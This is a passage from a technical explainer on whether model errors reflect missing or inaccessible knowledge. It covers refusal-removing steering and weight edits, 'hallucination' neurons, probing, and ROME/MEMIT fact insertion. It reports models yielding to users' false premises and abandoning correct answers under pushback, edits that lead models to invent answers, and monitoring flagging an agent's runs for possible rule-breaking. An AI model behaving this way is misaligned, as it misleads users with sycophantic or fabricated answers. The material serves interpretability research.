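Karpathy's case shows why a model's recognition of a name is a poor guide to whether it knows a particular fact about the person. His name weakly activated some of the "known answer" features, which seems to have been enough to stop the model from apologising, even though it could not name one of his papers.

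The account is incomplete. The researchers had to change features far beyond their normal strength to get clear effects. Raising the "unknown name" features also didn't make the model decline to answer about Jordan, as it should have if those features worked as described.

### Known and unknown names in Gemma and Llama

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in models with public weights. They used the versions of Gemma 2 with about 2 billion and 9 billion weights, and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

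The researchers took almost 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked each model about their attributes, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest.

To find features, they used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that approximate a vector $x$ in the residual stream as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set:

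$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here $b$ is a fixed vector, $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $a_j(x)$ is how active the feature is. For most features, $a_j(x)$ is zero at any given token. Each feature's score was the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did. A feature active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75. The researchers wanted features that distinguished known from unknown names of every kind, so they compared features by their lowest score across players, films, cities and songs.

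The best features were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma, the known-name feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name feature was active on "20 Angry Men" and an invented player, "Wilson Brown". The researchers also tested the features on 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name feature was active on 53% of them and the known-name feature on 6%. The model can't have known most of these songs, so the unknown-name feature misses many unknown names, while the known-name feature is wrongly active on far fewer.

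They then *steered* the version of Gemma trained for conversation, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_j$$

The experiment used 100 questions about unknown names, with $\alpha$ large enough that the added vector was about twice as long as the original one. Adding the unknown-name direction made the smaller Gemma decline almost every question. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent answers. For example, Gemma declined a question about Wilson Brown without steering but made up an answer with it.

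Ferrando and colleagues also made a permanent weight edit. If $d$ is the unknown-name direction, scaled to length 1, they changed every matrix that writes to the residual stream as follows:

$$W' = W - d\,d^{\top} W$$

This is a removal edit like the one GPT-6 Astra made to Qwen, but its coefficient is 1 instead of 6, so it deletes the component along $d$ instead of reversing it. No layer can then write along $d$, and refusals fell sharply. They also fell in Llama, where adding the known-name direction had not reduced them, so removing the "unknown" signal worked more reliably than adding a "known" one.

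These results measure how often the model refused, not how often it was right. The 100 questions were about names for which the model had got every tested attribute wrong, so most of the answers it gave once the edit stopped it from refusing were probably false. The researchers acknowledge that a model could know a person but fail on the attributes they tested, so some of the answers may have been true.

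Besides prompting an apology, the unknown-name feature affects the attention involved in recalling facts. In Geva and colleagues' account of recall, attention heads extract the right attribute from the subject's position. Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads attend less to unknown names than to known ones, and that adding the unknown-name direction to a known name reduced attention to that name.

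A false "unknown" signal could therefore interfere with recall itself, and removing it might restore the model's recall of a fact as well as its tendency to answer. But if the weights hold no fact about the name, stronger attention to the name can't retrieve one.

### When the intervention brings its own answer

A small experiment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, is a reason for caution about the invented answers. It used the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which only continues text and has not been trained to decline. After "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model gave "basketball" a probability of 72.8%. For Batkin, the most likely word was "golf", at 12.1%, and "basketball" had 3.4%.

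The author found 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin and added them to the run on Batkin's name. Adding them at twice their usual strength raised the probability of "basketball" to 12.5%, making it the top choice. At five times, it fell to 1.6% and the top choice was "course".

The post describes this as entity recognition inducing a hallucination. A simpler explanation is that the features taken from a prompt about Jordan included information about basketball, which the intervention copied to Batkin. There was no refusal to remove. If Batkin had been a real basketball player, the answer would have been correct without drawing on any information about him stored in the model. An experiment on blocked knowledge has to rule out this kind of copying, for instance by taking the added features from prompts about people with different professions.

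The post's control experiments are also evidence against a small, separate circuit for recognising names. Switching off the 4,697 features lowered the probability of "basketball" for Jordan by about 30 percentage points, but switching off the same number of random features lowered it by about 29. Switching off the 106 features that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein, but for none of the invented names, had less effect than switching off a random set.

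A model can also recognise a name and be confident about a false fact. In the post, when the model was given an Arabic sentence about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, its first choice was Dubai, at 31.9%. Switching off refusal can't correct this kind of error, because the model isn't refusing.

### Neurons that go with false answers

Anthropic and Ferrando's team studied what makes a model decline to answer. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that make a model answer when it shouldn't. They call these *H-neurons*, short for hallucination-associated neurons.

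They asked each model questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining. For each neuron they measured its share of the MLP's output while the model was writing the words of the answer itself:

$$\mathrm{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert h_t^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}$$

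where $h_t$ is the MLP's output at token $t$ and $h_t^{(j)}$ is the part that comes from neuron $j$. They trained a classifier to predict false answers from these shares, with a penalty that set the weight of most neurons to zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 MLP neurons, they make up about 0.01%, or roughly 35.

On new TriviaQA questions, the classifier for that model told right answers from wrong ones 76.9% of the time, compared with 62.0% for one that used random neurons. It did almost as well on biomedical questions. But on questions about things that don't exist, the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B was right only 43.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

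Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. The higher the factor, the more likely models generally were to accept a question's false premise, such as that cats have feathers, and to follow made-up information in a prompt. The researchers conclude that the neurons drive a general tendency to go along with the user, which includes answering questions when the model lacks the knowledge.

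Suppressing H-neurons should make a model decline more, so it is the opposite of removing a refusal. If the model lacks a fact, suppressing them can at best produce an honest "I don't know".

One of Gao and colleagues' tests does measure how often a model swaps a right answer for a wrong one. The model answers a question, the user writes "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model answers again. Suppression generally made these swaps rarer. The model could clearly answer correctly, since it had just done so before giving in to the user. This is the closest the study comes to recovering an answer the model could already give, though some of the questions were maths problems and not facts to recall.

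The study doesn't report the models' accuracy on plain factual questions after suppression, although the researchers used this measure when choosing how many neurons to include, to avoid damaging the model. They write that simple suppression or amplification "proves insufficient for effective control".

### Whether suppression adds right answers

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, did measure accuracy. They repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B with stricter rules for labelling answers and selected nine neurons. They also tested MedGemma 4B, a related medical model, on biomedical questions. They counted declining to answer as wrong.

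| Model and test | Unchanged | Selected neurons off | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Suppression lowered the number of right answers in both models. On TriviaQA the number fell by about 12 in every 500. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it by about seven, more than half as much. The researchers describe the effect as significant beyond the random baseline, but their significance test compares suppression with the unchanged model.

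The scores can't show whether suppression also reduced false answers, because a refusal counts as wrong and a model that replaced 50 false answers with refusals would get the same score. Accuracy didn't rise, though, as it should have if recovered facts were common.

The neurons are also hard to identify reliably. Of the 22 that Cavus and colleagues selected in Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons the method did not select. When they repeated the selection on resampled data, the sets overlapped only moderately. The chosen neurons can still be useful for detecting false answers, but many others could probably replace them.

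They may also be specific to a subject. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained detectors in six areas, including law, finance and general knowledge, on five models. The chance that a detector ranked a random wrong answer above a random right one averaged 0.783 in the area it was trained on and 0.563 in a different one, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Some of these areas, such as judging the sentiment of financial news and finding security flaws in code, hardly involve recall. Gao and colleagues tested transfer only between sets of factual questions, so both results can be right. But a single edit to the neurons found with a trivia test probably won't be enough to reduce false answers in every subject.

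### From a single run to the weights

Most of these experiments changed the model's activations while it was running, without changing its weights. How well the results apply to a permanent edit depends on the kind of change.

Multiplying a neuron's activation by $\alpha$ at every token has the same effect as multiplying its weight column by $\alpha$. Switching off H-neurons throughout a run is therefore the same as zeroing their columns, so the accuracy figures from Cavus and colleagues also apply to that weight edit.

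Steering is harder to make permanent than the deletion of the unknown-name direction, which was already a weight edit. Ferrando and colleagues added a direction only at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the question. A weight edit can't target those positions unless some neuron already responds to them. Anthropic's features belong to a second network and don't correspond to single columns in Haiku, so a permanent version would need a new search for weights with the same effect.

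A permanent edit also affects every name. During a run, a researcher could choose to suppress the refusal only when the model is known to have information about the person. Deleting the unknown-name direction from the weights removes the warning that a name is unknown, both for Wilson Brown and for any real player the model had wrongly treated as unknown.

### Released answers, true and invented

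These experiments suggest that removing a refusal should let a model state a fact if its weights hold it, and lead it to invent an answer if they don't. The evidence for invention is fairly good, since Haiku made up a sport for Batkin and a paper for Batson, and Gemma made up an answer about Wilson Brown. The evidence for recovering stored facts is indirect. Researchers could make a model withhold an answer it had, but none of these studies removed an existing refusal to give a stored fact and then checked whether the model answered correctly.

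Such facts may be uncommon. According to Anthropic, a model declines when a name doesn't activate its features for familiar things, so the questions it declines are disproportionately ones it can't answer. But E4B could fall into a repetition loop whether or not it had stored the next episode title. Removing refusals is therefore likely to produce a larger share of false answers than removing loops does.

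How a test scores refusals could hide this. Suppose a model declines 100 questions but has stored the answers to 20 of them. After an edit, it answers all 100, getting those 20 right and the other 80 wrong. A benchmark that gives no marks for either a refusal or a wrong answer would show a gain of 20 points. But a user would also get 80 false answers, with no warning about which ones were false.

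A direct test would need two groups of questions the model declines to answer, one where other prompts show that it has stored the answer and one where they show no sign of it. The same edit should then produce many more right answers in the first group than in the second, and more than a matched random edit does.

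## Measuring whether a fact is absent or only out of reach

To divide questions into these two groups, researchers need a test that detects a fact in a model even when the model answers wrongly. Calderon and colleagues built such a test for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ran it on 13 models from Google and OpenAI.

### Ten tasks for each fact

One of their facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. They turned each fact into ten tasks:

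- Two tasks supply the opening of the Wikipedia article up to the point where the answer appears. In one, the model has to continue the text after "along with bassist". In the other, it has to answer a question about the bassist's name.
- Two *direct* questions ask for the bassist without the article, one in wording close to the original and one in everyday language.
- Two *reverse* questions ask which band Paterson formed, again in two wordings.
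- Four multiple-choice questions repeat the direct and reverse questions with four options each.

Each model attempted every task eight times with thinking and eight times without. For models that had no trained thinking mode, the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning instead. A model passes a task if it gives more right answers than wrong ones. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of the first two tasks, and as known if the model passes all four direct and reverse questions. The researchers did not allow thinking in the first two tasks, because a model might then work out the answer instead of recalling it.

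The results put each fact into one of five profiles. The table gives the share of facts in each profile for six of the models.

| Model | Stored, recalled directly | Stored, recalled only with thinking | Stored, not recalled | Not stored, but known with thinking | Not stored, not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 0.8% | 4.0% |
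| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 0.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.6% | 7.4% | 32.8% | 0.9% | 35.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 0.4% | 56.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 85.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts despite having stored them. With thinking, this fell to 11% to 12%. Most of the two models' errors were therefore recall failures.

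Part of the gap follows from the definitions, since passing at least one of two tasks is easier than passing all of four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task, it would appear to store 99% of the facts but know only 66%. But GPT-5 still failed on 17% of the facts it had stored when judged only on the two direct questions, which have the same answer as the storage tasks.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

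Recall failures are more common for obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with those from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. When a model of this size gets an obscure fact wrong, it has usually stored the fact but failed to recall it.

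The direction of the question also matters. GPT-5 answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse questions about facts it had stored. But in the multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one. A simpler possibility is that once "Love and Money" appears among the options, the model recalls that band's bassist and checks whether he is Paterson, which uses the association in its original direction, from band to bassist. The weights hold the fact under either explanation, but under the second they may hold no link from Paterson to the band that an edit could make accessible.

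When the direction stayed the same, switching between formal and everyday wording had no significant effect in any of 104 statistical comparisons. These comparisons were of averages, so answers about individual facts may still have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

### Answers that a model can rank but not write

This test can find a fact only if the model writes it in some context. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) looked for facts that a model holds but almost never writes.

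They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions each, on people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and the researchers added the right answer to the list if it hadn't come up. They then scored all the candidate answers and measured how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one:

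$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\Omega$ is the set of all pairs of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$, and $S$ is the score. The bracket equals 1 if the right answer scores higher and 0 otherwise.

Some of the scores were external, such as the probability that the model would write the answer, or the probability that it would label the answer correct when prompted. The internal score came from a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses the vectors inside the model as it processes a question and an answer to estimate whether the answer is right.

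Gemma 2 9B provides an example of a fact that is out of reach but not absent. The researchers asked it which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76.1% and "Volvo" 1.2%. It never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The researchers compared each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones, for eight pairs in total. The model's probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, and the probe ranked it higher in all eight.

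On average, the internal value of $K$ was 40% higher than the best external one. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These percentages compare ranking scores, so they don't mean that the models encode 40% more facts than they output.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. In about one in eight of these (7.2% of all questions), the model never wrote a right answer in any wording and gave the expected one a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong candidate. For most of the others, the probe did not rank the right answer first, so the model may lack those facts, or a better probe might find them.

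### Whether the test supplies the answer

Both methods give help that an ordinary question doesn't, and this help could provide the answer. A Wikipedia passage may contain enough clues for a good guess. A probe is trained on labelled answers, so it may learn facts from them that the model lacks.

Calderon and colleagues cut each passage off before the answer appeared and left out answers that were easy to guess. Gemma 3 1B passed the storage test for only 14% of the facts, which also suggests that the passages reveal little about the answers. A larger model could still infer more from the same passage. However, passing the test also predicts better recall without the passage. When models with a trained thinking mode did not know a fact directly, they recovered it by thinking for 40% to 65% of the facts that had passed the test, but for no more than 20% of the others. A control with facts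 from after a model's training ended would show how often the passage alone is enough to produce the answer.

Gekhman and colleagues took three precautions with the probe:

1. They trained it on about 2,000 other questions and removed facts that overlapped with the test.
2. They used only training questions that the model could answer, and paired its right answer with a wrong answer to the same question. The probe therefore had to learn which answer was right, and could not simply learn to recognise questions the model finds easy.
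3. They measured ranking within each question, so a general sense that the model is on familiar ground would not improve the score.

These precautions make it very unlikely that the probe had learned the tested facts, but it could still have learned general patterns. For example, products often carry their maker's name, and a probe that had learned this would favour the two Volvo answers without any information about the B58. Training the same classifier on only the words of the questions and answers would show how much such patterns contribute.

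Even a perfect probe would only show that the information exists somewhere in the model. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they made sure the right answer was among the candidates, it rose to 32.0%. A removal edit cannot add a candidate to the list, so it would have to change the model enough that it writes the answer unaided.

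### Recall failures with nothing to remove

The strongest models have stored nearly all the facts in the Wikipedia test, so many of their apparent knowledge gaps are recall failures. Thinking recovers many of these facts with the weights unchanged, and the reasons it helps suggest that recall often fails because the model needs something more, such as time or a reminder. Recall failures therefore don't necessarily mean that a behavioural circuit is blocking the facts.

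In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models that can answer with thinking on or off. They asked simple factual questions, most of which needed no chain of deductions, and measured the share for which at least one of up to 100 answers was right. Thinking raised this share for every model, and in some cases nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B. More varied guessing could produce such a gain, but Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made the Gemini and GPT-5 models right more consistently, which more varied guessing alone can't explain.

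To find out why thinking helps, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This filler contains no information about the question, but it raised accuracy on single answers from 20.6% with thinking off to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the model seems to benefit from the extra computation that comes with more tokens. On the first set, however, results got worse once the filler went beyond about 2,000 tokens, and filler never helped as much as real reasoning.

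The rest of the gain came mainly from facts the model recalled while reasoning. The researchers extracted these facts, deleted any that gave away the answer, and put the remaining list in the prompt with thinking off. This recovered most of the improvement. Relying on recall is risky because some of the facts the model produces are false, and the final answer was more likely to be wrong when the reasoning contained invented facts.

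Training can improve recall as well. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, for correct answers to TriviaQA questions. Its score on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Its score on Natural Questions, a set drawn from Google searches, rose from 30.7% to 34.9%. Because the rewards were for TriviaQA answers, training probably did not teach the model most of the answers to Natural Questions. The model apparently got better at recalling what it had already stored, although its written reasoning did not look clearly better.

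A removable cause is still possible in particular cases, such as a false signal from Gemma's unknown-name feature. But a model's failure to state a fact it has stored is weak evidence of such a cause, because the model would give the same wrong answer if it lacked a reminder.

### What changes in small models

Most of the weight edits with large effects were made to small models, including E2B, E4B and Qwen3.5-0.8B, so the figures for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 are a poor guide to them. Gemma 3 is a closer match, although it is a generation older than the edited Gemma models.

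Of the facts that Gemma 3 27B got wrong even with thinking, it had stored 58%. The 4B model had stored 34% of the facts it got wrong, and the 1B model 13%. If a small model fails on an obscure fact, the fact is therefore more likely to be absent than out of reach. The names of constellations and presidents appear far more often in training text than most of these Wikipedia facts, so a small model may well have stored a larger share of them.

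By Calderon and colleagues' figures, Gemma 3 1B directly recalled about 6% of the facts it had stored, 4B about 24%, 12B about 37% and 27B about 47%. This suggests that size helps with recall, although they write that a larger model stores more but doesn't necessarily recall more of what it stores.

Small models therefore store many facts that they fail to recall. Gemma 3 4B could recall 10.4% of the facts directly but had stored 42.9%. A repair that made every stored fact accessible would roughly quadruple the number it could recall, but the other 57% would still be missing. That is the most such a repair could achieve, and Astra's edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B did not produce a gain close to that size on MMLU-Pro.

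Reasoning also seems to help small models less. Ma and Hewitt found that reasoning raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on TriviaQA from 45.2% to 60.1% and Olmo-3-7B-Think's from 41.4% to 55.1%, but a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights improved only from 11.8% to 12.7%. *Thinking to Recall* reports larger relative gains in less capable models, but the weakest model in that study has 32 billion weights.

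Whether a model was trained to think may matter as much as its size. In the three larger Gemma 3 models, which had no trained thinking mode, step-by-step reasoning made it more likely that at least one of eight answers was right, but made consistently right answers rarer. Calderon and colleagues interpret this as more varied guessing. Gemma 4 models have a thinking mode, so they might gain more from reasoning than Gemma 3 did.

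### Asking agents to tell the difference from the weights

All these tests require running the model. An AI agent that could recognise missing knowledge from the weights alone would save a great deal of effort and could avoid attempting removal edits when the knowledge is missing. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested whether current agents can do this in *WeightBench*.

The benchmark has 42 tasks on reading, repairing, building and compressing networks. In five of them, the agent must refuse impossible edits without also refusing those that are merely difficult. Some of the requested edits would release an ability the model already has, while others would require knowledge it never learned. The agent works in a closed environment where it can't train the model or run it freely.

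Three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) scored between 0.485 and 0.500 on all five tasks. Marasini and colleagues describe this as essentially random guessing, but the scores are unusually uniform for guesses. The agents may instead have consistently favoured one verdict, since an agent that always gave the same verdict would also score about half if possible and impossible edits were equally common.

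OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.260, but its judgement wasn't necessarily worse than chance. It attempted each task only once, and a run scored zero if the agent submitted no valid answer or if monitoring software flagged it for possible rule-breaking. The software flagged seven of the model's 38 runs across the whole benchmark, and nobody had yet reviewed them.

The benchmark also assumes part of what it tests. Marasini and colleagues treat any edit that needs absent knowledge as impossible within the permitted budget. But an agent that already knows a missing fact might be able to write it into the model's weights, as Astra did with its knowledge of handwritten digits. If an agent judged such an edit possible, the benchmark would count that judgement as wrong even if the edit would have worked.

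The low scores therefore show that these agents could not reliably make the distinction under WeightBench's rules. They provide little evidence about agents that can question the model, as Astra could when it edited Qwen.

### Diagnosing one missing constellation

Five tests, in order, would help establish why E2B's list of constellations never got past Volans to Vulpecula, the little fox.

1. **Recognition.** Ask which of four names is a modern constellation, with Vulpecula as the right answer and three that astronomers no longer use, such as Felis and Noctua, as the others. Shuffle the options and ask eight times. A model that guesses at random will be right more than half the time in only about 3% of such tests. Success suggests that the weights hold something about Vulpecula, though the model may have rejected the other names instead. Failure suggests missing knowledge, provided the model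 passes the same test for Virgo, which it did list.

2. **Rephrasing.** Ask which constellation represents a fox, then which animal Vulpecula represents. Also supply a passage that leads up to the name and stops just before it. If the model writes "Vulpecula" in reply to the short question, it can recall the name and the problem lies in producing the list. If only the passage brings out the name, this is a recall failure.

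3. **Repeated sampling.** Ask 1,000 times for a constellation beginning with V. There are only four: Vela, Virgo, Volans and Vulpecula. If the model writes "Vulpecula" even a few times, its weights almost certainly hold the name, because it is unlikely to invent it. The fox question would be less suitable here, since a model that picked from the 88 names at random would get it right about 11 times. A complete failure doesn't prove that the name is absent. A model that writes it once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 37% chance of never writing it in a given 1,000, and the probe in *Inside-Out* found some answers that never appeared at all.

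4. **Thinking.** Repeat the short questions with thinking on. If the model now answers correctly and consistently, extra computation or reminders can overcome the recall failure, and no edit is needed. If it still fails, that is only weak evidence of missing knowledge in a model as small as E2B.

5. **Supplying the fact.** State in the prompt that Vulpecula is one of the 88 constellations, then ask for the whole list again. If the model includes it, it can write the name once it has the information, and the earlier tests help show whether the information was absent or out of reach. If the model still gets stuck on Volans, the loop can block even a name that is in front of it. Mentioning Vulpecula might also disturb the loop, so a second prompt should mention a constellation that the model already lists correctly.

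If E2B passes the first two tests but still repeats Volans in the fifth, the best diagnosis is a blocked ability, and an edit that removes the loop should restore Vulpecula to the list more often than a matched random edit does. If E2B instead fails the first four tests and includes Vulpecula only when the prompt contains the name, the weights probably don't hold the name, and someone will have to supply it.

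## Writing absent facts into a model by editing and by training

Someone who knows a fact that a model lacks can insert it into the weights with an edit, train the model on text that states it, or put it in the prompt. The best-known method for insertion edits is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. One of their examples changes the model's location for the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris.

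### How ROME computes an edit

ROME treats the down-projection matrix $W$ of one MLP layer as a lookup table. The matrix receives the activations of the layer's neurons, which ROME calls a key, $k$. It returns a value, $Wk$, which the layer adds to the residual stream. At the last token of "Space Needle", the value should contain information about the tower, including its city. The editor changes this in three steps:

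1. **Find the key.** The editor runs the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle", each with a different random opening, and averages the activations at the name's last token. The result is $k_*$.
2. **Find the target value.** With the weights fixed, the editor searches for a vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's usual output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to the way the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model goes on treating it as a tower.
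3. **Change the matrix** so that $k_*$ retrieves $v_*$.

The new information enters in the second step, because the editor has to name Paris.

The third step has an exact solution. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in use and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME assumes that training left $W$ as the least-squares solution to $WK \approx V$, which means that

$$W K K^{\top} = V K^{\top}$$

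The editor wants a new matrix $\hat W$ that minimises $\lVert \hat W K - V \rVert^2$, the damage to existing entries, subject to $\hat W k_* = v_*$. With a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat W K K^{\top} = V K^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $KK^{\top}$, leaves $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Since $C$ is symmetric,

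$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ and using the constraint then gives

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

The numerator is the difference between the output the editor wants and the weight matrix's current output. The edit is a rank-one change, as described in the first section. The matrix $C$ describes which directions are common among existing keys. Nobody has a list of the keys from training, so Meng, Bau and colleagues estimate $C$ by running the model on Wikipedia text.

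### An example with two dimensions

Suppose $W$ is the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Five keys are in use: four are $(1,0)$ and one is $(0,1)$, so

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Space Needle's key is $(1,1)$, which currently retrieves the value $(1,1)$. If the value's second number pushes the output towards "Paris", the editor might want the key to retrieve $(1,6)$ instead, a difference of $(0,5)$.

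Here $C^{-1}k_*$ is $(\tfrac14, 1)$, and its product with $k_*$ is $\tfrac54$, so $\Lambda$ is $(0,4)$. The edited matrix is

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac14 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key $(1,1)$ now retrieves $(1,6)$, as intended. But the edit has also moved the outputs of both existing keys towards "Paris". The common key $(1,0)$ now retrieves $(1,1)$, a shift of 1, and the rare key $(0,1)$ retrieves $(0,5)$, a shift of 4. Ignoring $C$ would have shifted each output by 2.5. Over all five keys, the total squared error is 20 with $C$ and 31.25 without it.

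ROME therefore protects the outputs for common keys by allowing larger changes to those for rare ones, and the output for any key that overlaps with the subject's can change. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, so the keys for unrelated subjects can overlap less.

### How well single edits work

Meng, Bau and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they compiled for this test. False statements test insertion well because a model that adopts one is very unlikely to have recalled it from training.

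"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" describes 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Each edit was meant to replace a true answer with a false one. The model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of cases before editing and in practically all cases afterwards. With rephrased prompts, it did so in 96.4% of cases after editing. For neighbouring subjects, where the old answer is still right, the model gave that answer the higher probability 78.1% of the time before editing and 75.4% afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also taught the model the new answers, but it reduced the score on neighbouring subjects to 40.4%.

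An insertion edit can therefore supply a fact that the model didn't have, but the result is narrower than what a person learns from being told it. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, used ROME to make Rome the capital of Canada. GPT-2 XL then completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". But it continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada's federalist system of government", and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, though it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

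Meng, Bau and colleagues acknowledge that ROME stores a fact in only one direction, so storing its reverse takes a second edit. They also warn that an edited model will produce further claims that have no basis. After they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

### From one fact to thousands

ROME inserts one fact at a time. To insert thousands together, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new subjects' keys and the columns of $R$ are the gaps between the wanted and current values, the change to a layer is

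$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\left(C + K_1 K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

MEMIT minimises the total error over old and new keys, so a new key need not retrieve its exact target. A setting that scales $C$ determines how much the old keys count. In the example above, with $C$ unscaled, the formula closes about 2.8 units of the 5-unit gap, but it moves the common key by only 0.6 and the rare one by 2.2.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights). The editor first finds the vector that the residual stream should contain after layer 8. Layer 3's target is a sixth of the difference between that vector and the current one, layer 4's is a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8, whose target is all of the rest. After changing each layer, the editor runs the model again to measure the remaining difference.

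With 10,000 counterfactuals inserted at once, GPT-J preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% when the prompts were rephrased. Its score on neighbouring subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. After 10,000 successive edits, ROME scored about 50% on all three measures, no better than chance. Its performance had already begun to deteriorate at 32 edits.

Later methods have tried to limit this damage. AlphaEdit, for example, restricts each update to directions that leave a protected set of facts unchanged. But Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DOW-KE*, found that with AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B, about a third of the intended change never reached the last edited layer. Each layer writes less than its share because the update formula balances new facts against old ones, and later layers then weaken and distort what earlier ones wrote. Scaling up all the updates equally made the edits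 more effective but did more harm to unrelated facts.

Chen and colleagues' own method adjusts the updates in all the edited layers together, using gradients from the model's final answer. In tests with many successive edits, it had the best overall score in five of six combinations of model and dataset. It changes only a few matrices and still works from a list of facts, but is otherwise close to ordinary training.

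### What insertion damages

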